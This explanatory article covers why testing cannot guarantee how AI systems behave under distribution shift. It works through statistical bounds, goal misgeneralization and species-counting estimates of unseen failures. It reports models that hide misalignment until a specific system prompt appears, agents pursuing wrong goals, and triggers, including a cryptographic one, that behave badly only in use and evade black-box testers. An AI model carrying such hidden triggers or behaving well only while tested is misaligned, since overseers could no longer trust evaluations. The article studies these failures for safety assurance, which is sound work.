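# Why an AI system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict and to plan for

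## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of its literature concerns particular disasters, such as a system gathering resources nobody meant it to have or deceiving the people who test it. Another argument is that a system's good behaviour in the situations where developers train and test it does not establish how it will behave in the different situations where people use it. If this is right, someone could know how to prevent every disaster described so far and still lack a reason to trust the system.

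### Training, policies and distributions

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In training, they run a program with a very large number of adjustable values on examples, score its outputs, and change the values to improve the scores. This produces a policy, a rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation. A situation is everything the system responds to on one occasion: the input, its tools, the history and the surroundings. Programmers can also write policies by hand, such as a thermostat's. The policy of a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, is stored in billions of numbers, and nobody can look through them to find out what the model would do on a future occasion.

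Language models also go through alignment training, in which developers reward, for example, responses that people approve of or that follow a set of written principles. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers reinforce a selection of good behaviours on the assumption, or hope, that the model will also behave well in the real situations that matter.

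A distribution gives the probability of each situation. A robot that cleans an office might meet a coffee stain every other day and a burst pipe once in ten years. Training, testing and use each have a distribution. If the distribution in use differs from the one in training or testing, the difference is called a distribution shift. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that have some chance of occurring under it. If nobody ever let a dog into the test office, situations with dogs are outside the support of the test distribution, however long the testing lasted.

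Situations are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. If they are, statistical methods can use a system's test record to calculate a bound on its failure rate, the share of situations in which it does something it must not do. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that developers often assume that training, testing and run-time data all come from the same distribution, which engineers call the closed-world assumption. In an open world, run-time data may come from a different distribution.

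### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Training and testing put a system through a sample of situations.
2. In use the system meets situations outside that sample.
3. Nobody can list all of those situations in advance.
4. Good behaviour in the sample does not settle what the system does outside it.
5. Therefore a plan that lists bad scenarios and handles them one by one is incomplete.

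Nobody disputes that training and testing cover only a sample of situations. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives two reasons to think that use goes beyond this sample and that no list of situations can catch up with it. The first is that covering every possible scenario in training seems impossible once the environment is general enough. The second is that the world changes, so a system may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the second reason with an advertising model whose owners fail to update it after the launch of the iPad.

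The argument depends mostly on the claim that the training data does not determine behaviour in other situations. Plaut illustrates this with a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that only ever held mugs and ingredients. In someone's kitchen, there is also a vase on the surface. The training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The developers can add vases to the data, but that fixes only one case, because other kitchens will contain other unfamiliar objects.

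A language model can behave well in one range of situations and badly just outside it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that trained an already misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) about coding, a substantial share of its answers were still misaligned. Because the model was misaligned to begin with, the result does not show how often ordinary training ends this way.

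Finally, showing that a plan is incomplete does not show that it will fail. The situations it leaves out may be harmless, or the system may behave well in them even though the plan did nothing to ensure this. To conclude that the plan is dangerous, one must also show that misbehaviour in some of the omitted situations would do great damage, and that the system is likely enough to misbehave there. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that research on distribution shift can establish particular ways of failing but not, by itself, a probability of extinction.

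### Who has made the argument

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem with a fictional cleaning robot. They deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, which they thought unnecessary and likely to invite speculation. Harsh cleaning materials that served the robot well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office had pets, a robot that had never encountered one might try to wash it with soap. They had seen the same fault in real speech recognisers, which were trained on clean recordings, did very badly on noisy ones, and often remained highly confident in their wrong answers. They therefore wanted a system facing a new distribution to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. They wrote that most machine-learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which good performance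 is guaranteed only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rare in practice.

In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues argue that programmers are unlikely to be able to hard-code a response to every possible failure in a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Hard-coding works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For example, programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed manoeuvre that takes over whenever it comes too close to the ground.

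At least one developer, Anthropic, makes a similar argument about its own product. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 according to Fortune (2026), sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It acknowledges that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and says that good judgment can adapt to new ones. It also says that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot. A developer that relies less on rules therefore gives up some of both advantages.

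Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI alignment since the early 2000s, uses the term "context disaster" for the case in which an AI system behaves well during development and badly afterwards. He illustrates the problem with two barrels of balls. Drawing balls at random from barrel A gives a statistical guarantee about the next balls from barrel A, but not about balls from barrel B. Draws from A may still be informative about B if the barrels are alike, but that inference depends on the likeness, which someone has to argue for.

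Yudkowsky says the argument about AI needs specific reasons to think that the barrels differ, a condition that people who repeat the argument sometimes drop. Without such reasons, it is only a general doubt about induction (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones), which anyone can raise against any test, including tests of bridges and medicines. Logic does not guarantee that electrons have the same mass after 1 January 2017 as before it, but no sensible person treats the two periods as two barrels. For advanced systems, Yudkowsky's reasons include the new options that open up as a system becomes more capable, and the possibility that a system behaves well in order to pass its tests. For ordinary machine learning, there is measured evidence. Plaut cites a study by Zech and colleagues in which neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on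 X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital.

### Types of distribution shift

General doubt gives no guidance, and its mathematical counterpart shows why. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, while the pictures stay the same. No amount of today's data could prepare it for that. Dive into Deep Learning concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution of the training data relates to that of the data the program meets later. Researchers therefore work with restricted types of shift between the two. In the notation used here, *x* is the input, *y* is the right answer, *p(x)* is the probability of an input, and *p(y|x)* is the probability of an answer given that input.

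In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between input and answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. The images are darker, but the same objects still count as pedestrians.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, *p(y)*, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. The textbook example is disease. Influenza causes the same symptoms in August as in January, but a much larger share of people with a cough have it in January, so a diagnostic program trained on summer data will diagnose influenza too rarely in winter.

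Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation program that has learned one region's usage will mistranslate the same word in another.

Engineers can partly correct for covariate shift by giving each training example a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training, so that examples typical of use count for more. This works only within the support of the training distribution, meaning the situations that had some chance of occurring in training. A situation outside the support that can occur in use would need an infinite weight, and there is no training example to attach it to. Amodei and colleagues add that nobody can test the assumption that *p(y|x)* has stayed the same, which they found particularly worrying for safety because a system can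 then fail without any sign of it.

### Rare, newly common and unforeseen

The argument concerns situations that the developers did not prepare for. These fall into three cases, which can be distinguished with simple arithmetic. Situations can be sorted into kinds, each a group in which the system behaves alike for the same reason. For each kind, let *a* be its share of the situations in testing, *b* its share of the situations in use, and *f* the fraction of its situations in which the system fails. The failure rate in testing is then the sum of *a* × *f* over all kinds, and the failure rate in use is the sum of *b* × *f*.

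Developers may know about a kind of situation but rarely see it in testing. Its *a* is small, so they have few examples and their estimate of *f* is poor or missing. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images, so the sign detector may never learn it. This can cause an accident even if the sign is exactly as rare on the road as it was in the data, so Plaut leaves such failures out of his account of distribution shift. The developers know which data they need more of, although some are expensive or dangerous to collect.

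A known kind of situation can be rare in testing but common in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose a system fails in one in ten situations of a certain kind and never elsewhere. If that kind makes up one in a thousand test situations, the failure rate in testing is one in ten thousand. If it makes up a fifth of the situations in use, the failure rate in use is one in fifty, two hundred times as high, though the system has not changed. Developers who have measured *f* for each kind can recalculate the overall failure rate once they know the new proportions.

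An unforeseen kind of situation is one that the developers did not think of, so their sum leaves it out. They don't know its share or its failure rate, and no one has a reason to measure them. The office pets are an example if the robot's makers never considered that people bring animals to work.

A situation is "out of distribution" if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, or is so rare in it that training barely covered it. Developers may still have foreseen it. A Chinese traffic sign is out of distribution for a car built for the European market, as Hodge and colleagues point out, but the car's makers know that such signs exist and have excluded them from the conditions for which they claim the car is safe. Conversely, a very large body of training text can contain kinds of situation that no developer foresaw.

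On this division, much of the real-world evidence that writers offer for the argument concerns kinds of situation that people could have named beforehand. A second hospital is easy to foresee. Plaut also cites a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, which US accident investigators traced in part to the car's inability to identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. That situation is easy to foresee too, because pedestrians often cross this way. Such cases are good evidence that systems fail when the distribution shifts, but much weaker evidence that nobody can list the kinds of situation in advance, so that claim needs separate support.

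### Failing at the task and succeeding at the wrong one

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, which Plaut retells, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand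 wall, still clearing the gaps and dodging the enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, so an agent that could not have reached the moved coin would count as incompetent instead.

The distinction between blundering and pursuing a wrong goal matters because the usual remedy for the first can make the second worse. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them, better predictions reduce its blunders, but they also make it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcome when the scoring is systematically off. A competent agent with a wrong goal can also reach far worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

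*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a wrong goal may also make a system bad at its job. The review presents this as partly reassuring, since developers are unlikely to release a system that is visibly bad at its job. But that applies only to faults that show before release, and the fault in CoinRun did not show until researchers moved the coin.

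## What a clean test record guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Suppose developers test a system in 10,000 situations and it never fails. If the situations in testing and use are drawn independently from the same distribution, this record puts an upper bound on the failure rate in use. If the distribution is different in use, the bound depends on how it differs, which the test results don't show.

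### Testing and use under the same distribution

Let *p* be the system's unknown failure rate. The probability that it passes one test is 1 − *p*. The tests are independent, so the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep is the one for which

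(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%.

People usually describe this result as a failure rate below 0.03% "with 95% confidence". This means that if many systems with failure rates above 0.03% each went through 10,000 tests, at least about 95% of them would fail at least once. It doesn't mean that a particular system has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, one would also need to know how common systems with higher failure rates were among those that reached the test. The 0.03% is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero.

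The rule also assumes that the system doesn't change during testing. Suppose it fails in test number 9,000, the developers retrain it, and the new version passes the remaining 1,000 tests. The new version has a clean record of 1,000 tests, so its bound is 0.3%. The developers could run it through the first 9,000 situations too, but they used some of those results to change the system, so those situations no longer count as fresh draws.

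### Rare failures over many uses

If people use the system a million times a day, a bound of 0.03% means the clean record is compatible with anything from no failures to 300 a day. How much this matters depends on the failure. A developer might accept 300 wrong film recommendations a day but not 300 wrong drug doses.

When even one failure would be too many, the risk to consider is the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses. This is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of failure in a single use. If the system fails once in a million uses on average, the risk is 0.1% over a thousand uses, 63% over a million and 95% over three million. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives this as one reason why near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. It adds that a single failure can spread, for instance if a system copies itself. The formula leaves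 this out because it treats failures as independent. Failures are often linked, since someone who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave can publish it, and thousands of others can then use it the same day.

Together, the two formulas show how much testing a strict standard would take. Suppose the developers want at most a 5% chance of any failure over *N* uses. The failure rate must then be no higher than about 0.05/*N*. To show this with a clean record, they need 3 divided by that rate, or about 60 × *N* tests, which is sixty tests for every expected use. This is infeasible for a widely used product, even if the situations in use are exactly like those in the tests.

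### The example of self-driving cars

In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If they never killed anyone, they would need to drive 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the 2013 death rate per mile. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

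This figure is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths before the estimate was that precise. Testing for more common failures takes much less driving. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a car does better. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

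Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven about that distance. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers. Most of these miles come from a service that was already open to the public, so they do not show that anyone could have gathered the evidence before release. Waymo also does not report fatal crashes separately, explaining in an analysis of its first 220.6 million miles that it had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

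The same analysis also shows how much a driving record depends on where the cars drove. Waymo's cities had no appreciable snow, so the data don't cover driving in it, and the comparison leaves out freeways. The company also pools the miles driven by successive versions of its software, so the record doesn't describe any single version. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. These limits don't cast doubt on the result for those streets, but the record alone doesn't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

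### When use differs from testing

The simplest such argument requires a limit on how much more common any situation can become in use. With the earlier notation applied to single situations, the failure rate in testing is the sum of *a* × *f* over all situations, and the failure rate in use is the sum of *b* × *f*. If no situation is more than *w* times as likely in use as in testing, then *b* is at most *w* × *a* for every situation, so each *b* × *f* is at most *w* times the matching *a* × *f*. The failure rate in use is therefore at most *w* times the failure rate in testing.

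After *n* clean tests the bound becomes 3*w*/*n*. With 10,000 tests and *w* = 100, it rises from 0.03% to 3%, and the developers would need a million clean tests to bring it back to 0.03%. The actual failure rate may rise by much less, or fall. It rises by a factor of *w* only if all the failures lie in situations that became *w* times more common. The argument also assumes that the same action in the same situation counts as a failure in both settings, and concept shift can make this assumption false.

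In long interactions, *w* can become very large even if each step changes little. Suppose a certain type of user sends twenty messages in a conversation, and each is 1.5 times as likely in use as it was in testing, given the conversation so far. The whole conversation is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely. With 10,000 clean test conversations, the upper bound on the share of conversations that contain a failure is close to 100%.

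If a situation had no chance of appearing in testing, *a* is zero and no value of *w* is large enough, so there is no bound of this form. The system could fail in that situation every time, and the test record would look the same. The developers can still bound the failure rate in another way if they know how much of the use such situations make up. They need the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of situations. The situations in which the system fails are one such set, so the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate in testing plus this distance.

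Suppose 1% of a taxi's trips in a new city involve snow, the taxi was never tested in snow, and its trips are otherwise the same. The distance is 1%, so a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate rises to 1.03%, which holds even if the taxi crashes on every snowy trip. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same reasoning to developers who test on an imitation of real use. If the imitation is within a distance τ of reality, it adds an error of at most τ to their estimate of the failure rate.

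This bound is often very loose because it allows for failure in every situation that has become more common. In the earlier example, where one kind of situation grew from one in a thousand to a fifth, the true failure rate in use was 2%. The bound based on *w* is also 2%, but the bound based on total variation is about 20%. The distance is also hard to measure. Two samples of text from the same source will share almost no long passages, so a lack of overlap between a sample from testing and a sample from use is weak evidence that their sources differ.

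Ben-David and colleagues published a more practical bound in 2010, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and it compares the two distributions only in ways that matter to the type of classifier in question. Leaving aside a correction for the size of the samples, it is

error in use ≤ error in testing + *D* + λ

Two classifiers of the given type may disagree at different rates in testing and in use. *D* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single classifier of that type could achieve.

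The proof compares the developers' classifier with a reference classifier, the one with the lowest total error. In use, the developers' classifier can only be wrong where the reference is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most *D* more often than in testing, and in testing they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the reference's error in use, *D*, and both classifiers' errors in testing gives the three terms.

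The developers of the pneumonia detector that learned from one hospital's X-rays can measure its error in testing with diagnosed X-rays from that hospital. To estimate *D*, they also need X-rays from the second hospital, but no diagnoses, because they can see that two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. They do need diagnoses from the second hospital to measure λ, because it includes the reference classifier's error there. If they have none, they have to assume that some single classifier would do well at both hospitals.

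That assumption fails in the earlier example, where cats and dogs swap labels overnight. *D* is zero and the error in testing may be zero too, but any classifier that is right today will be wrong tomorrow, so λ is 100%. The bound still holds, but it is useless, and nobody could tell this from today's data or tomorrow's unlabelled pictures.

### What tests alone cannot reveal

All these bounds need some fact about use. One might hope that a cleverer method could do without it. Srivastava proves that none can, by working out how large an error a tester must sometimes make when they have only test results to go on. The tester sees the model's outputs but not its inner workings, and wants to estimate the failure rate in use. The model may have a trigger, a set of situations in which it behaves badly. In all other situations it behaves exactly like a safe model. The result uses four quantities:

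- ε is the highest probability that a situation in testing belongs to the trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that a situation in use belongs to it.
- *m* is the number of test situations, which come independently from the test distribution.
- *L* is the difference in average loss between trigger situations and all others, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an outcome is. If a failure scores 1 and anything else 0, *L* = 1 means that the model always fails on the trigger and never elsewhere, or the reverse.

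Whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the average error of the estimate is at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in 100,000 test situations (ε = 0.00001) but in a tenth of the situations in use (δ = 0.1). The tester runs 10,000 tests, and *L* = 1. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and δ*L*/4 is 0.025, so the error is at least about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. For the same 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.03%, but that bound is on the failure rate under the test distribution, and the tester here wants to know the failure rate in use.

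The proof compares two models. The safe one never fails, and the other has the trigger and fails in a tenth of the situations it meets in use. A fair coin decides which one the tester receives. With a probability of about 0.905, none of the 10,000 test situations belongs to the trigger, so the two models produce identical records and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate below the midpoint of 0.05 is more than 0.05 too low for the unsafe model, and an estimate of 0.05 or more is at least 0.05 too high for the safe one. So whenever the records are identical, there is an even chance that the tester is wrong by at least 0.05. The tester's expected error, averaged over the two models, is therefore at least 0.905 × ½ × 0.05, or about 0.023, so the expected error for one of them must be at least that large.

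This calculation understates the tester's minimum error. For any single estimate, the errors for the two models add up to at least 0.1, so their average is at least 0.05, which would double the bound.

Srivastava's paper is a preprint by a single author, and the proof of another of its theorems still contains an abandoned calculation followed by a correction. The two-model proof does not depend on that theorem. It uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard statistical technique, and is short enough for a reader to check. Its result also agrees with the bound based on *w*. In the example, the trigger is 10,000 times as likely in use as in testing, so the bound, 3*w*/*n*, is 300%, which rules out no failure rate. Srivastava's result shows that nobody can give a reliable answer from the test record alone, so the formula is not at fault.

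More tests would help up to a point. A tester who wants a 95% chance of encountering the trigger needs about 3/ε tests, which is the rule of three in reverse. That is about 3,000 tests if the trigger appears in one in a thousand test situations, and 300,000 in the example above. But the tester does not know ε, so they can't tell from a clean record whether they have run enough tests.

Testers can also write their own prompts to look for failures, instead of waiting for situations to come up. For testers who choose their own queries, Srivastava's bound is (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), which is about 0.000002 in the example, ten thousand times smaller than before. To defeat a tester who can try any input, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same small chance of hitting it. The trigger is then, on average, just as rare in use, so missing it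 causes only a small error. If a trigger is common in use, like snow, a tester can usually try it on purpose, provided that somebody thinks of it.

One exception is a trigger that works like a password, easy to use for those who have it but practically impossible to guess. Srivastava describes a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the solution to a problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without a secret key. The environment where the model is used holds the key and supplies a solution every time, so the model always misbehaves in use, but testers have almost no chance of finding out. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it is more relevant to sabotage than to faults that arise by accident in training.

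### Assumptions that restore a bound

The bounds describe worst cases, and it is fair to object that real models may be different. Srivastava concedes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a system's alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. He also describes this as a worst-case result, and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. But the objection does not by itself provide a bound for real models. That requires identifying what is different about them, or about how people use them, and then checking it.

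If the developers know which kinds of situation matter, and their tests of each kind are representative of that kind in use, they can test each kind separately. Suppose they distinguish ten kinds and run 1,000 clean tests of each. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for any one kind. If they want 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, they need a higher confidence level for each, which raises the bounds to about 0.53%. The overall failure rate in use is then at most about 0.53%, however common or rare each kind becomes. The same 10,000 tests gave a bound of 0.03% before, but only for one particular mixture of situations.

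To check whether the tests of one kind of situation are representative, developers can divide that kind into smaller groups and see if the system does equally well in all of them. If it never fails, they need a finer measure, such as how close it came to failing. Some researchers also use this measure to extrapolate from small tests to rare failures. This check doesn't cover the kinds of situation that nobody listed. If those make up a share *u* of use, the bound becomes 0.53% + *u*. If *u* is 2%, most of the bound comes from the unlisted kinds, and further tests of the ten known kinds cannot reduce that part.

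Developers can also assume that *w* is small and check this once they have records of real use. A common method is to train a classifier to tell recorded inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and rates an input as nine times as likely to come from use as from testing, then nine is an estimate of *b*/*a* for that input. This works for situations that occur often enough to appear in the records. By the rule of three, a kind of situation that is absent from 10,000 recorded uses may still make up 0.03% of use, which is 300 uses a day for a system used a million times a day.

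Another assumption is that the system behaves similarly in similar situations, so a clean test also covers situations close to the one tested. Developers can check this by making small changes to the test inputs and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Passing such a check is evidence only about the changes they tried, and a modest change in the input can be enough to alter the behaviour. One misaligned version of GPT-4.1, for example, gave no misaligned answers until its system prompt was about coding.

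Finally, a fault may leave traces inside the model. Some methods for finding planted triggers look for inputs that produce unusual patterns of internal activity. Srivastava's worst-case trigger leaves no such pattern, but a real one might. The paper also calculates how many samples a tester would need if they had a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state to tell whether the trigger is active. The calculation assumes that the tester has samples from real use and knows how often the probe is wrong, which is hard to find out without examples of the trigger.

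A limited release can provide those samples. If the first 10,000 uses are a random sample of later use and none of them ends in failure, the rule of three directly bounds the failure rate in use, without estimates of *w* or λ. However, any failures in this period affect real users. The bound also holds only while the distribution of uses stays the same, so a new group of customers or a new tool for the system can invalidate it.

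## Why the situations cannot be listed or counted

Testing each kind of situation separately gives a useful bound only if the developers' list of kinds is nearly complete. People who doubt that a nearly complete list is possible often start with the number of things an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, could do. With ten choices at each of 50 steps, an agent has 10⁵⁰ possible courses of action. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10²⁷. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) give the growth in possibilities with each added step as one reason why training covers so little of what agents do in use.

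### Inputs and kinds of situation

The difficulty depends on the number of kinds of situation rather than the number of situations, so large numbers like these are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, yet programs trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits recognise more than 99% of new ones. A calculator that adds two 20-digit numbers has about 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, but one rule covers them all, and an engineer can prove the rule correct without trying them.

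*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the raw number of states and a smaller "effective" number. One of its datasets records people wearing motion sensors during 14 activities. The researchers also sorted the recordings into six ranges of sensor tilt and three levels of movement. That allows 252 combinations, but only 78 appeared in 1,533 recordings. Some of the others may only be uncommon, but many almost never happen, such as running with very little movement.

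The number of kinds of situation that developers need to test depends on how many features must coincide to change the system's behaviour. Suppose a situation has ten features with ten possible values each, which makes ten billion possible situations. If a single value is always enough to cause a failure, ten tests can include every value once. If two values must coincide, developers need at least 100 tests, because any two features have 100 pairs of values. If three must coincide, they need at least 1,000, and if all ten must, they need to test all ten billion situations. Anyone who argues that there are too many situations to test therefore has to show that failures depend on many features at once, or that the features themselves are hard to list.

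There is some evidence that the features are hard to list for language models. CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, describes the "glitch tokens" that researchers found in OpenAI's GPT models. These models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers choose the tokens from a sample of text before training. One odd string was common enough in that sample to get its own token but was missing from the training text, so the model never learned how to handle it and responded erratically. This one feature was enough to cause the failure, but a tester would have had to think of that string among countless others.

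Developers also cannot find the kinds of situation by looking at situations alone, because the kinds depend on how the system works. One model may treat two conversations alike while another treats them differently, and models that both treat them alike may do so for different reasons. Retraining a model can also change which situations belong together. In practice, developers have to observe the system and sort what they see.

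### Estimating what is still unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed, and their methods also work for failures. Suppose developers draw 10,000 conversations independently from everything people use a chatbot for, and each conversation contains at most one failure. They find 120 kinds of failure, of which 40 occurred once, 20 occurred twice and the rest more often.

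OpenAI has a method that could help to produce such a record. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) writes that some failures are discovered only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. She and her colleagues had AI models read conversations in which the user's mood worsened, decide whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, and group the failures by theme, without a list of failures to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. For the estimates below, however, developers would need a random sample of all conversations, since failures that don't upset anyone count too.

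The probability that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. It works because a conversation picked at random from the record contains a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 only if that kind occurred once in the whole record, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 conversations. The next conversation comes from the same distribution, so it should have almost the same chance of containing a new kind.

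Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the German Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it worked, but Good forgot it and had to justify the estimate another way.

One of the confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues compare has a margin of 1.96 × √(*k*₁ + 2*k*₂)/*n*, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice and *n* is the number of observations. Here the margin is about 0.18 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. This approximation holds under certain conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution, which its appendix takes from McAllester and Ortiz (2003). For 10,000 observations,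 the guarantee's margin is about five percentage points, more than ten times the estimate.

If people have a million conversations a day with the chatbot, an estimate of 0.4% means that about 4,000 of those conversations contain a kind of failure missing from the record, even if the developers can name 120 kinds.

Software testers use the same estimate, Good–Turing, when they have found no failures. They feed a program random inputs and count the kinds of behaviour that result. *STADS* (2018) explains that any error still hidden must belong to a kind of behaviour that has not yet appeared. The chance that the next input exposes an error is therefore at most the chance that it produces a new kind of behaviour. The rule of three usually gives a tighter bound, but testers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether more tests like these are still turning up new behaviour.

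### Why there is no upper limit

The developers might also want to know how many kinds of failure there are in total. The rare ones are the most informative. As *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, species that are certain to turn up in a sample reveal almost nothing about those that are missing. The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator uses only the kinds seen once and twice:

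total ≥ kinds seen + *k*₁²/(2*k*₂)

In the example this is 120 + 40²/(2 × 20), or 160. The formula follows from the probabilities of rare events. If a kind occurs *m* times on average in a sample of this size, the chance of missing it is about e⁻ᵐ, of seeing it once *m*e⁻ᵐ, and of seeing it twice *m*²e⁻ᵐ/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected numbers missed, seen once and seen twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number missed is at least *k*₁²/(2*k*₂) when *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the expected numbers seen once and twice. The developers have only the observed numbers, so 160 is an estimate of a minimum, and chance can make it too high.

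The minimum is exact if all the rare kinds are equally frequent. For example, if 109 kinds each occur once in 10,000 conversations on average, a sample of 10,000 would be expected to miss 40 of them, include 40 once and include 20 twice. The 40 missing kinds would then make up 0.4% of conversations, matching the Good–Turing estimate. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) reports that Chao's formula can severely underestimate the true total when frequencies differ widely.

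No such formula gives a maximum. Suppose there are a million further kinds of failure, each occurring once in a hundred billion conversations. Together they would occur in one conversation in 100,000, so there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them. If it contained none, the developers would have the same record whether there were 160 kinds or 1,000,160. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, prove that, without assumptions about how common the kinds are, any method that gives a reliable upper limit must often give infinity. They quote Good's opinion that one can usually estimate only a lower bound, because there may well be a huge number of extremely rare species.

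Estimates of the total also vary widely with the method. In one of Mao and Lindsay's examples, researchers had found 1,825 genes in 2,586 fragments of genetic material. The estimated total ranged from about 4,100 to 10,000 genes depending on the formula, and one established formula gave a negative number.

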